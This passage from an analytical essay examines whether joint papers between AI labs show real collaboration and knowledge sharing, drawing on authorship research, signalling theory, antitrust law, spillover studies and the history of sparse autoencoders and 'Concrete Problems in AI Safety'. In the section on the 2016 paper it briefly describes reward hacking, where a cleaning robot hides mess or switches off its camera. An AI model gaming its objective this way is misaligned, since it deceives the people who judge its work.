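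Whoever counts the joint papers could also note how many authors each lab had on each paper and whether the paper reported a joint experiment or argued a position. The count should include each lab's total number of papers and the number with any outside author, so that readers can compare the number of joint papers with the number expected by chance.

A count made today could show a fall in joint papers for 2026 simply because some records were late. Riedel and Deibel found that technical papers from safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. They could not explain the drop, but suspected that some organisations had not yet listed their recent work.

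## What a name on a paper does and does not record

Even a complete count of joint papers would measure collaboration accurately only if the people who sign a paper worked on it together and people who work together end up signing one. Both assumptions often fail. In 1997 the science-policy researchers Katz and Martin concluded that co-authorship is a "rather imperfect or partial indicator" of collaboration between individuals. *The sum of it all* (Paul-Hus, Mongeon and colleagues, 2016) summarises their argument that much collaboration never leads to a joint paper, while people who had only indirect contact sometimes become co-authors.

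### Joint work without a joint paper

In 2002 the sociologist Grit Laudel interviewed researchers and analysed 133 publications to measure how much collaboration author lists leave out. According to Paul-Hus and colleagues, a third of the contributions received only an acknowledgement and about half received no public mention, which leaves roughly a sixth for authorship. Ponomariov and Boardman, who surveyed academics about their collaborators in 2016, also found many cases of collaboration without co-authorship.

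Laudel's proportions may not hold for AI companies. Their employees probably have more reason than most scientists not to mention help they received, since a public thank-you can reveal to an employer that someone has been talking to a competitor.

A count of joint papers would miss the joint evaluation that OpenAI and Anthropic carried out in 2025. Each company tested the other's models, as Felstead describes, but published its own report. If one person from each company had signed a list of recommendations instead, the count would have recorded a tie between the companies.

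Acknowledgements name some of the contributors whom author lists omit. Paul-Hus and colleagues used software to find the people thanked in about a million papers from 2015, excluding names such as Marie Curie that usually referred to a grant. About 36% of the papers had at least one named person in their acknowledgements. Physics papers had on average 10.7 authors and only one acknowledged person, while in biology about a third of all contributors appeared only in the acknowledgements. Counting acknowledged people along with authors considerably reduced the differences in team size between disciplines, so some of the apparent difference in collaboration came from whom each discipline lists as authors.

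The same could be true of AI labs. If one lab lists everyone who comments on a draft as a co-author and another only thanks them, the first will appear to collaborate more. Someone counting ties could record acknowledgements as a separate, weaker link. A note thanking a competitor's employee for comments suggests that the person saw the work before publication, which is more than some co-authorship ties show. But authors thank people for anything from an important idea to help with the manuscript, and often don't specify which. The database that Paul-Hus and colleagues used stores acknowledgements only if they mention funding. A lab that pays for its own research may have no funder to thank, so it would be safer to read the papers themselves.

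### Names without joint work

Medical journals have the best-known rules on who counts as an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends listing someone as an author only if they contributed substantially to the work's design or data, helped draft or revise the text, approved the final version, and agreed to answer for the work's accuracy. Someone who only read a finished draft and agreed with it would not qualify.

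Many listed authors don't meet this standard. An honorary author is someone listed on a paper without having contributed enough, perhaps because they run the department or because their reputation will help the paper. Estimates of how common this is depend on how surveys measure it. In pooled surveys of health researchers, 26% thought that at least one co-author of a particular paper had not earned a place. The figure was 18% when respondents saw the editors' conditions, and 51% when they listed what each co-author had done and the survey team compared the lists with the conditions. Researchers apparently judge their colleagues more leniently than the conditions allow.

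Some departments routinely list their senior members as co-authors. *Automatically listing senior members of departments as co-authors is highly prevalent* pools ten surveys in which about 20% of health researchers reported this practice, although the surveys were of low quality. *A Systematic Review of Research on the Meaning, Ethics and Practices* found that 29% of researchers across disciplines reported experience of authorship misuse, either their own or other people's. These figures can't be carried over to AI labs, which have different habits, but they are high enough that a listed author can't be assumed to have done some of the work.

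A tie between labs is most vulnerable to honorary authorship when it depends on a single author. Suppose one author in five were honorary, at random. A lab with one author on a paper would then have a 20% chance of having contributed nothing, and a lab with two would have a 4% chance. In practice the risk probably falls more slowly, because a team that adds one honorary author is likely to add others for the same reason.

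When a paper has scores of authors, readers often can't tell what any one of them did, according to Davenport and Cronin (2001) in *Who dunnit?*. In high-energy physics, everyone in a project goes on a standard alphabetical list, and everyone on that list is named as an author of each paper. One physics paper in 2015 had more than 5,000 authors. Cronin (2001) argued in *Hyperauthorship* that growing author lists challenge the classical idea of an author, and that in biomedicine they had led people to question the trustworthiness of scientific publishing.

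AI safety papers have far fewer authors than papers from large physics experiments, but position papers have a problem that those experiments don't. The work consists of discussion and writing, so some signatories may have argued over every paragraph for months, while others may have sent two comments and agreed to add their names. In the second case, a name records agreement more than work, as it would on a petition.

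A contribution statement, which lists who did what, can help readers tell these cases apart. Davenport and Cronin proposed a standard notation for these statements so that readers could follow a person's contributions from paper to paper. A later scheme, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), has 14 roles, including designing the study, writing software, running experiments, providing resources, drafting the text, and reviewing and editing it. Digital Science, a research technology company, says the scheme was created because a person's position in the author list had become a poor guide to what they did.

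For a paper from two labs, the listed contributor roles show whether both sides did any of the technical work. If one lab's staff ran the experiments and the other's only reviewed and edited the draft, the second lab may have learned little more than it would have from reading the published paper a few weeks later. If people from both labs wrote the software, they almost certainly saw some of each other's working methods. But the roles don't show who worked with whom, and two people credited with running experiments may have run separate ones. The authors also assign the roles themselves, so a team that lists an honorary author may also credit that person with work they didn't do.

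### What a signature costs a lab

A joint paper may be a signal from the companies that allowed it, even if nobody learned anything from the work. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used the example of education to show when a signal is credible. Suppose employers cannot tell which applicants are productive. A productive worker is worth 2 to them and an unproductive one is worth 1. Studying is easier for productive workers, so a unit of education costs them 0.5 and the others 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else.

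A productive worker then spends 0.75 on education to earn an extra 1, which is worthwhile. An unproductive worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain and does better without it. Education therefore identifies the productive workers, although in this model it teaches them nothing.

The same reasoning applies to labs. Let B be what a lab gains when recruits, customers and regulators believe it is careful. A signal separates careful labs from careless ones if a careful lab would lose less than B by sending it and a careless lab would lose more than B. Suppose B is 10. If a careful lab loses 1 by signing a position paper and a careless lab loses 2, both will sign, and outsiders will learn nothing about which lab is careful. If a careful lab loses 6 by letting a rival test an unreleased model and a careless lab loses 15, only the careful lab will allow the test.

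A high cost is therefore not enough on its own to show that a company is careful. A joint experiment can take months of staff time, much more than commenting on a position paper, but a researcher's month costs a careless company about as much as a careful one. Spending that time shows only that the company thought the project worthwhile, possibly for the publicity.

When a company reviews a position paper before publication, it mainly needs to check for embarrassing statements and accidental leaks. For a joint experiment, it may also have to approve the data, the description of its model and the other lab's access to that model. This takes more effort, and a lab with poor results has more reason to stop the paper.

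What a lab discloses for a joint paper distinguishes it from other labs better than its name on the paper does. An argument built from published research reveals no secrets. An experiment on an unreleased model may show a competitor how the model fails, which is a greater risk for a lab whose model fails often. The risk is much lower if the experiment uses only models already on sale, because the competitor could have bought access anyway. A joint experimental paper therefore doesn't always show that the labs took a large risk, and readers should check what each lab gave the other access to.

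A commitment to act would be a strong signal if it were specific. If a lab promised to withhold any model that failed a named test, outsiders could catch it breaking its word, so it would have a reason not to make the promise unless it meant to keep it. Most position papers instead recommend what "developers" should do, which binds nobody. Authors may also say that they speak only for themselves, as they do in the 2025 paper on chain of thought, and then the company has only given permission. Refusing permission might even hurt the company more than giving it, if its researchers resented the refusal or left because of it.

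### Antitrust law

Cooperation between competitors also carries legal risk. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, including price fixing, as automatically illegal, or illegal "per se". They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms.

Felstead thinks joint testing, sharing incident reports and building models together may raise no serious antitrust concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most such work under the rule of reason. An agreement to pause development is much riskier, because a court could see it as a plan to restrict output and condemn it automatically. Exchanging release dates or pricing plans is also dangerous. Felstead adds that a competitor with access to an unreleased model might be able to infer commercially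 sensitive information from it.

Openly published work should carry less antitrust risk than private exchange. Companies that want to coordinate prices or launches benefit from information their customers lack, but anyone can read a published paper, and a paper on how to test models need not mention prices or launch dates. Still, publishing an unlawful agreement doesn't make it lawful, and publishing a paper doesn't remove the risk from the calls and drafts its co-authors shared.

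A company with cautious lawyers might approve a joint public position paper but refuse a private exchange that would have taught it far more. Outsiders would then count one more joint paper, even though the lawyers had blocked the more useful cooperation.

Congress has reduced the legal risk of joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason instead of condemning them automatically. Partners who notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. The law covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so Felstead expects that many safety collaborations would qualify. However, the rule-of-reason protection applies to people who make or carry out a contract, and researchers at two labs who decide to write a paper together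 may not have one. The law also excludes agreements to restrict output, so a joint pause would probably get no protection.

Labs also have less government guidance than before. In December 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines had treated joint research as presumptively lawful if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it. Felstead doubts that this presumption would have helped frontier labs much, but argues that uncertainty about the law can deter labs from cooperating even where they would win in court. Private plaintiffs can also sue over a collaboration even if the agencies do not object to it.

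In September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press, 2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the development of AI, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They rely heavily on public statements. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

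The plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement, which is more relevant to joint papers because senior employees of several labs signed it. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. But they treat the July statement as an early sign of coordination.

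To win, the plaintiffs must show that there was an agreement. Felstead explained before the lawsuit that a lab which pauses on its own runs little risk, and that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination between competitors as a violation of section 1. Several executives praising the same idea on the same day may not be enough. But defending a lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins, and the labs' lawyers now have an example of a jointly signed text cited in a complaint.

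The legal risk of a joint paper depends a great deal on its subject. A shared experiment on testing methods probably carries little risk, while a position paper recommending that labs slow down together could carry more, even though it requires little else from them. Both careful and careless labs could be sued, so the risk makes signing better evidence of sincerity only if careful labs want the project enough to accept a risk that careless labs would avoid. Otherwise, the risk just reduces the number of joint papers.

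### Why a cheap paper can still matter

Spence's test concerns what a paper reveals about the companies behind it. A paper that fails it can still change what those companies do by making it easier for them to coordinate.

Suppose two labs each have to decide whether to keep a safety practice that slows them down a little. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 4. A lab that drops it gets 3 whatever its rival does, and a lab that keeps it alone gets 0. A lab that thinks its rival will keep the practice with probability p can expect a payoff of 4p from keeping it too, so it should keep it when p is above 0.75. If each lab puts p at 0.5, both will drop the practice, although both would be better off if they both kept it. A public paper in which staff at both labs endorse the practice might raise p to 0.8. Both labs would then keep the practice, even if signing the paper changed none of the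 payoffs.

Publishing the paper helps because it creates what game theorists call common knowledge. Each lab may already have heard privately that its rival favours the practice, but still worry that the rival doubts *its* intentions. Once both labs have seen the names on the published paper, each knows the other's position, knows that the other knows its own, and so on.

The argument depends on the payoffs, though. If a lab could get 5 by dropping the practice while its rival kept it, dropping it would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A paper that takes little effort to sign would not help, and a lab might sign one insincerely in the hope that its rival would keep the practice. Joint papers are therefore more likely to work for practices that labs are happy to keep as long as others do, such as a common way of reporting test results, than for practices that a lab could gain a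 large commercial advantage by dropping.

A paper can also help a researcher defend a safety practice inside a company. The researcher can show managers that their own colleagues endorsed the practice alongside a competitor's staff, and point out that outsiders will notice if the company drops it. A disclaimer weakens this argument, since the company itself never endorsed anything, but managers may still prefer not to have to explain the change. Outsiders will rarely hear about such conversations. This kind of influence works through pressure and shared expectations, so even if a paper is very influential, one lab may have learned nothing from it about another's methods.

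### A checklist for joint papers

Readers can ask the following questions about any paper with authors from rival labs. They should not add up the answers into a score, because access to an unreleased model is much better evidence of shared knowledge than, say, a detailed contribution statement.

1. Does the paper report new data? If it does, somebody did more than discuss and write, although one lab may have done all the experiments.
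2. Did either lab give the other access to a model? Access to an unreleased model, or to parts of a model that customers can't see, means much more than access that anyone could buy.
3. Did the labs share code while they were working? A public record of changes to the code may show that people from both labs wrote it. Code that one lab released on publication day may have reached its co-authors no earlier than everyone else.
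4. Is there a contribution statement, and what did each lab's staff do? Shared technical roles are better evidence than a role in reviewing the text. If there is no statement, the acknowledgements may still mention who provided data or computing power.
5. Do the authors say that they are not speaking for their companies? If so, their signatures are evidence of their own views and of little more than permission from their employers. The lack of a disclaimer does not amount to a company's endorsement either.
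6. Did the same teams work together again? A second project suggests that both sides found the first one worthwhile, provided that the authors had not simply become colleagues in the meantime.
7. Did either company change what it does? This comes closest to showing a knowledge spillover, especially if the company adopted a method that its partner had used and not yet published. The company may also have planned the change already, or learned the method from the finished paper like any other reader, so the dates matter.

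## Whether co-authors learn from each other

A company that changes its methods after writing a paper with a rival may have learned from the rival. Or the two companies might have ended up with similar methods anyway, because people tend to write with others who already share their interests. Economists have spent more than thirty years trying to separate these explanations, mostly with data on patents and academic papers. Their work suggests that close collaborators do learn from each other, but that much knowledge also reaches people who have never worked with its authors.

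### Patent citations

In 1993 Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson used patent citations to test whether knowledge spreads more easily to inventors nearby. The economist Paul Krugman had written two years earlier that knowledge flows "leave no paper trail by which they may be measured and tracked", but they argued that patents leave one by citing earlier inventions. Counting local citations would not be enough, because chip companies cluster in Silicon Valley and would often cite patents from there wherever they got their ideas. So they matched each citing patent with a control patent of about the same date and in the same technology class that did not cite the original. Among citations to patents from 1980, excluding companies' citations of their own patents, the citing patents were two to six times as likely as the controls to come from the original's metropolitan area.

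This result depends on how well the controls match. Two patents in the same class can cover quite different technologies, and a patent on the same narrow problem as the original may be more likely both to cite it and to come from the same city. *Isolating Personal Knowledge Spillovers* (Balsmeier, Fleming and Lück, 2023) notes that later studies with more sophisticated matching found weaker local effects, though often still significant ones.

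A citation also doesn't prove that the inventor learned anything from the earlier patent. In 2000 Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Michael Fogarty reported a survey that asked inventors about patents they had cited and about a similar "placebo" patent they had not. The inventors knew more about the cited patents, so citations carry some information. But only about a quarter of the answers indicated a clear spillover, and about half indicated none. Such errors partly cancel out across thousands of patents, but would be a serious problem in a study of half a dozen labs.

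Patent examiners are a large source of these errors, because they add citations to inventions the inventor may never have heard of. According to *Patent citations as a measure of knowledge flows*, examiners insert two-thirds of the citations on the average patent, and all of them on 40% of patents. *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers* (Thompson, 2006) uses examiners' citations as a baseline. Examiners do not pick up ideas from an inventor's neighbours, so their citations show roughly how local a patent's citations would be without personal contact. American inventors' own citations were 25% more likely than examiners' citations to match the citing patent's state or metropolitan area. This gap is far smaller than the one in the 1993 study, although the comparisons differ.

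In *Collaborative Networks as Determinants of Knowledge Diffusion Patterns*, Jasjit Singh (2005) estimated how the chance that one patent cites another varies with whether their inventors were linked through past collaborations. Hardly any of the possible pairs of patents cite each other, so the study compared pairs that do with a weighted sample of pairs that don't. Inventors who had worked together were more likely to use each other's knowledge, and the chance fell as the chain of collaborators between two inventors grew longer. Citations were also more common within a region or a company, but collaboration accounted for a good part of this. Among inventors with close ties, being in the same region made little further difference.

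Singh's result is close to what people assume about joint papers between labs. But inventors choose their collaborators. Two battery chemists may work together and cite each other because few others work on the same problem, in which case they would have cited each other even without collaborating.

### Losing a co-author

One way around this problem is to study collaborations that ended for reasons unrelated to the research. In *Superstar Extinction*, a 2008 working paper published in a journal in 2010, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied the sudden deaths of 112 eminent life scientists. They followed 5,267 of the scientists' co-authors at American medical schools and compared nearly all of them with similar researchers whose own eminent co-author had not died. For example, if the bereaved group's output rose from 10 papers to 11 while the comparison group's rose from 10 to 12, this method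 would estimate a loss of one paper.

They weighted each paper by how often other articles cite its journal. On this measure, the co-authors' output fell by about 8% after the star died. Part of the fall was inevitable because the co-authors could no longer write new papers with the star, but their output without the star also fell by about 5%. The loss became statistically significant three or four years after the death, and the co-authors' output did not recover.

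A famous scientist can help colleagues without sharing knowledge, for example by getting them grants or introducing them to people. If losing this help explained the fall in output, co-authors of well-connected stars should have had larger falls. Azoulay and colleagues found no significant difference for stars who had sat on grant panels or for those with the highest betweenness in the co-authorship network. Closeness in subject seemed to matter more. Their estimates imply that output fell by about 17% for the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and by about 6% for the others. This pattern fits a loss of ideas better than a loss of favours, although they could not rule out every kind of favour, such as influence over journal editors.

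In the life sciences, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually run the laboratory. Azoulay and colleagues also looked separately at "accidental" co-authors, who had only ever appeared with the star when both were in the middle of the author list. These people had no net loss after the star died, though the difference from other co-authors is statistically weak. On the 2025 chain-of-thought paper, 741 of the 820 possible pairs of authors are two people in the middle of the list. AI papers don't always follow the same ordering convention, but if most of those pairs resemble the accidental co-authors, a count that treats them all as channels for knowledge will be much too high.

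The deaths show what co-authors lose when a whole relationship ends, including its conversations and advice, but not what any single joint paper contributed. The stars were also academics, who had less reason than a company's employees to hide methods from a co-author. Some of the collaborators' earlier success may also have come from belonging to the dominant group rather than from knowledge gained from the star. Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) describes a follow-up study which found that after a star's death, collaborators published far less in the star's field while other scientists published 8% more. These newcomers' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, which suggests that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star.

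*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) seems at first to contradict the idea that scientists learn from those around them. It covers physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. The Nazi government dismissed between 13% and 18% of them in 1933 and 1934, mostly because they were Jewish or had Jewish ancestry. Some departments lost many excellent scientists and others lost none. Yet those who remained in the affected departments did not become less productive than scientists elsewhere, even when Waldinger looked only at colleagues with the same specialism.

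But when the government dismissed a co-author of average quality, a scientist's productivity fell by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Mathematicians wrote together too rarely to study. Many of these co-authors worked in different departments, so Waldinger's results suggest that people learn by working together, not merely by being near each other. As with the star scientists, some of the loss could be joint papers that were never written, but Waldinger reports evidence of an effect beyond this.

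The two studies differ on how long a tie lasts. Waldinger found a loss only among scientists who had published with the dismissed colleague in the previous four years. In the study of sudden deaths, the average pair had last published together about nine years earlier, and recent co-authors did not lose significantly more than others. This affects how long a joint paper should count as a tie between labs. If Waldinger's result applies to AI labs, a joint paper from 2016 is little evidence of learning in 2025.

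Balsmeier and colleagues come closest to separating knowledge spread by people from knowledge spread through documents. They found 1,621 American patents on which exactly one inventor died between the application and the grant and all the surviving inventors lived in other cities. If inventors pass on knowledge in person, a patent whose Stanford inventor died and whose Berkeley inventor lived should get fewer citations from around Stanford than from around Berkeley. People in both places can read the same patent, so differences between inventions cannot explain a gap. Patents received 26% fewer citations from within 20 miles of the dead inventor than from within 20 miles of the survivors. The gap shrank with distance and over time.

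The average patent received about 21 citations, of which about 3.4 came from within 20 miles of any given inventor, so a 26% cut in those nearby citations is less than one citation per patent. Only 28% of citations came from within 150 miles of an inventor, and beyond that distance the death made no significant difference. Most of the inventors who cited these patents apparently did not need to live near anyone who had worked on them. But citations don't capture tacit knowledge, so they may understate the value of personal contact.

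### A method that spread without a joint paper

AI safety has a well-documented case of knowledge passing between rival labs through publications. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, and each number usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites such a list as a combination of "features", drawn from a much larger set, of which only a few are active at once. Many of the features turn out to correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. In the 2023 versions, training minimises

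(reconstruction error) + λ × (total strength of the active features)

where the first term keeps the rewritten version faithful to the original, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly the second term discourages the network from using many features.

Independent researchers and Anthropic published the sparse autoencoder method within three weeks of each other. On 15 September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors, from EleutherAI, Apollo Research and other small organisations, posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* followed on 4 October and broke a 512-neuron layer of a very small model into more than 4,000 features.

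Google DeepMind published an improved version of the sparse autoencoder on 24 April 2024. The penalty on total strength makes the network underestimate how strong the active features are. For example, if a feature's true strength is 10 and the network minimises (10 − f)² + 2f, the result is f = 9. Google DeepMind's "gated" version calculates which features are active separately from how strong they are, and applies the penalty only to the first calculation. On 6 June OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features, an idea from a 2013 paper by two academics in Toronto. OpenAI used this method to extract 16 million features from GPT-4. Both labs' papers cite Cunningham's group and Anthropic.

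The survey of inventors showed that a citation can be a courtesy, but these labs also ran each other's methods, and they didn't need a joint paper to do it. Anthropic reported tests of the Google DeepMind and OpenAI versions in its research notes for June 2024. On 19 July, 43 days after OpenAI's paper, Google DeepMind published another version and compared its performance with that of OpenAI's.

The author lists confirm this, as none of these papers is credited to two frontier labs. Staff from all three labs co-wrote the 2023 paper on extreme risks, but none of its 21 authors is listed on any of the papers on sparse autoencoders. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the OpenAI paper, had announced a move to Anthropic nine days before the paper came out. A database that recorded each author's employer on the day of publication would therefore show a tie between OpenAI and Anthropic, though the paper was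 OpenAI's work.

Job moves also make it harder to credit publication alone. Neel Nanda, who led the Google DeepMind team, had previously worked at Anthropic. Gabriel Goh, who co-wrote the OpenAI paper, had written earlier interpretability papers at OpenAI with Chris Olah. Olah later co-founded Anthropic and led its work on sparse autoencoders. Cunningham had joined Anthropic by May 2024. These people may have exchanged advice privately, and their shared background probably helped them understand each other's papers quickly. Still, the public papers contained enough for rivals to build and test the method.

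Some practical know-how seems to have taken longer to spread. Large sparse autoencoders tend to develop "dead" features, which almost never become active and waste computing power. In May 2024, Anthropic reported that about 65% of the 34 million features in its largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead. A few weeks later, OpenAI reported 7% for its autoencoder of 16 million features, and described the starting values and the extra training term that had kept the number down. The two labs used different models and settings, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a colleague at OpenAI could probably have saved Anthropic some trouble, though the advice would have given Anthropic a head start of a few months at most, because OpenAI then published the techniques.

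By 2025 the labs had drawn different conclusions about sparse autoencoders. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that they did worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and said it would give them lower priority. Anthropic had largely moved on to a related tool for tracing a model's computation from one layer to the next, but still used sparse autoencoder features to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. OpenAI used sparse autoencoders in June to find features that made models behave badly after training on narrow, harmful examples. In December, Google DeepMind released a new collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its open Gemma 3 models. Even the discouraging results were public, so a lab could learn from a competitor's project without having taken part in it.

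### What is left for co-authorship to measure

If a lab publishes a method in full, its rivals can learn it without having written a paper with that lab. Co-authorship can therefore measure, at most, what co-authors share beyond their publications, including tacit knowledge, early warning of results and news of failed experiments. Two labs with no joint papers may learn far more from each other than two labs with several, if the labs without joint papers publish more of what they find.

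The additional knowledge can still be valuable. In *Pipes, pools, and filters*, Singh, Kryscynski and colleagues (2016) examined 69,476 patents and found that new knowledge reaches inventors through both direct and indirect contacts, while "combinatory" knowledge passes from direct contacts but not easily from indirect ones. If combinatory knowledge includes knowing how to fit existing pieces together, as its name suggests, it resembles much of what a lab needs to know to make a published AI method run on a large model. A lab might hear about a promising method from anyone but need a collaborator to get it working.

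### A test for AI labs

Researchers could test whether joint papers help labs learn from each other by comparing how quickly labs adopt each other's published methods. For each safety method, they would record which lab published it first and when every other lab first used it in a paper, released code or a report on a new model. If labs with an earlier joint paper adopt each other's methods sooner than labs without one, joint papers may indicate that knowledge passes between the labs.

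Some methods are easier to adopt than others, so the comparison should be between labs facing the same method, much as Balsmeier and colleagues compared inventors of the same patent. A simple model would be

adoption rate = r(t) × e^(θT + γE)

Here r(t) is the method's usual adoption rate t months after publication. T is 1 if the two labs had an earlier joint paper and 0 otherwise, and E measures how much the receiving lab had already published on the subject. The model needs E because labs with strong research groups both absorb new methods faster and are more attractive as co-authors. If θ is 0, joint papers make no difference. If it is 0.4, labs with a joint paper adopt at about one and a half times the rate of the others. Labs that have not adopted a method by the end of the study should stay in the data as "not yet", since dropping them would make adoption look faster than it was.

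The example of sparse autoencoders shows why ties need a careful definition. Google DeepMind published its version nearly seven months after Anthropic's first paper, and OpenAI published its own after eight. All three labs had signed the paper on extreme risks, so if that counts as a tie, T would be 1 for both DeepMind and OpenAI. If a tie required a joint experiment on interpretability, T would be 0 for both. Under either definition, the difference in speed couldn't be used to measure the effect of co-authorship. The test needs some pairs of labs with ties and some without, so it should include companies such as Meta and Microsoft and count joint experimental papers separately from position papers. The star-scientist study also suggests giving more weight to ties between people who work on the same subject. The main comparison should exclude learning from human preferences, because OpenAI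 and DeepMind developed it together and neither had to adopt it from the other.

A positive θ could still mean only that similar labs tend to write papers together and to choose similar methods. Azoulay and colleagues checked their result by assigning invented dates for a co-author's death to researchers in the comparison group, and found no effect. A similar check here would use pairs of labs that wrote their first joint paper only after one had adopted the other's method. If those pairs were already quick to adopt each other's methods, the joint paper cannot be the reason. Researchers who had moved between the two labs would need a separate variable, since studies suggest that inventors who change firms take knowledge with them.

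The small number of labs will limit how much anyone can conclude, because six labs form only 15 pairs. Thirty methods, each with five possible adopters, would give 150 observations, but many would involve the same pairs, so they would not be independent. Labs also use methods before they disclose them, and some never disclose them. If labs that write with rivals are more open in general, they will appear to adopt methods sooner even when they started at the same time as other labs.

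Adoption dates may also fail to show tacit knowledge. Collins's laser builders had the published design but could not get it to work, and a lab with a good paper might likewise start promptly and then waste months. Comparing first attempts would also be useful, for example by the share of dead features in each lab's first large autoencoder. If labs with joint papers start no earlier but make fewer mistakes that their co-authors had already learned to avoid, adoption dates alone would not show what they had gained.

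## Multi-lab papers from 2016 to 2021: a shared agenda and a shared experiment

Four well-known safety papers from 2016 to 2021 have authors from both OpenAI and Google, counting DeepMind as part of Google. Three are position papers. The fourth reports an experiment that OpenAI and DeepMind ran together. AI companies later used its method to train their chatbots.

### How "Concrete Problems" came about

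The 2016 paper began at Google Brain, where Dario Amodei and Chris Olah worked. Amodei recalled in an August 2016 interview, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016), that earlier research on how machine learning systems go wrong was scattered across unrelated subfields. The more famous warnings were about machines smarter than humans and came from people outside machine learning, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Amodei wanted to review the existing research in one place and set out problems that people could study in systems they were already building.

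Amodei and Olah led the work, and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI joined them. Amodei and colleagues describe five problems, using a cleaning robot as their example:

- **Negative side effects.** A robot whose only goal is to move a box may knock over a vase in its path.
- **Reward hacking.** A robot that earns points when it sees no mess may cover the mess up or switch off its own camera.
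- **Scalable oversight.** The robot can't ask about every object it finds on the floor, so it has to learn from a few answers what it may throw away.
- **Safe exploration.** A robot can try out different ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Cleaning habits that a robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Both companies presented the paper as a collaboration. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wrote on Google's research blog that Google believed in "rigorous, open, cross-institution work". OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) credited Google Brain researchers with leading the paper and invited other groups to propose joint papers. Krakovna (2016), writing from outside both companies in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, described it as a Google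 Brain agenda with co-authors from elsewhere.

Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic. In a recorded conversation that Anthropic published, one of the company's founders called the paper "almost a kind of political project". Many researchers did not take safety seriously at the time, so the aim was to list problems that people would accept as reasonable and to find credible authors at several institutions. The founder had talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper, and now thinks that it was important for building consensus but did not pick the right problems.

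If the organisers wanted several institutions on the title page, the number of institutions is weak evidence of how much those institutions taught each other. The co-authors may still have done a lot of work. Amodei told Conn that they all worked together for some time, but also that they found they shared the same general perspective. Some of the ideas were also older than the collaboration. The paper credits informal writings by two of its authors as the inspiration for parts of it, and a reader at any lab could have found those writings without joining the project.

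### Friends, funders and a non-profit

Many of the authors also knew each other outside work. Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, welcomed the paper in June 2016 and said that four of its six authors were "friends and technical advisors" of the organisation. He did not name the four or say that Open Philanthropy had paid for the work. No institution had more than three authors on the paper, so the four came from at least two institutions.

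A circle like this could explain both the joint paper and the agreement among its authors. People who advise the same funder meet each other, read each other's drafts and probably hold similar views to begin with. They could have exchanged ideas in the same way without writing a paper together. Someone who counts the paper as a tie between Google and OpenAI may therefore mistake openness among friends for openness between the two organisations. But friends may also be more willing than strangers to explain unpublished details, so people in the circle may have shared more knowledge with each other than the paper contained.

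Christiano's case shows that assigning people to organisations can be hard. The title page lists Christiano under Berkeley, but according to the acknowledgements, Christiano did a minority of the work as a contractor, some of it at OpenAI. Christiano also co-wrote OpenAI's announcement of the paper, so OpenAI's involvement went beyond Schulman, its only listed author. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, supported Christiano with a grant. It also published Krakovna's article and Conn's interview, so some of the paper's early publicity came from an organisation that had helped to fund it.

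The authors' employers were also probably not rivals in the usual sense. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* described OpenAI as "a nonprofit company focused on AI research". OpenAI was half a year old and had no commercial product, so Google had few sales to lose by sharing research with it.

The two organisations competed for researchers, and Amodei left Google for OpenAI within about ten weeks of the paper's publication. But their outlooks may have been similar. A summary of Amodei's views in 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) described people at OpenAI as thinking much like those at DeepMind, but in a smaller team. The 2016 collaboration was probably more like one between a company and a university than one between today's frontier labs. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and began selling access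 to its models in 2020, so co-authorship from then on is better evidence about commercial rivals.

### The human-preferences experiment

By 2017 Amodei and Christiano were both at OpenAI, and they worked with DeepMind on a problem close to scalable oversight. Shane Legg of DeepMind, who had commented in detail on the 2016 paper, was a co-author on the new work. The 2016 agenda may have helped start the experiment, but people who were already reading each other's drafts might have worked together anyway.

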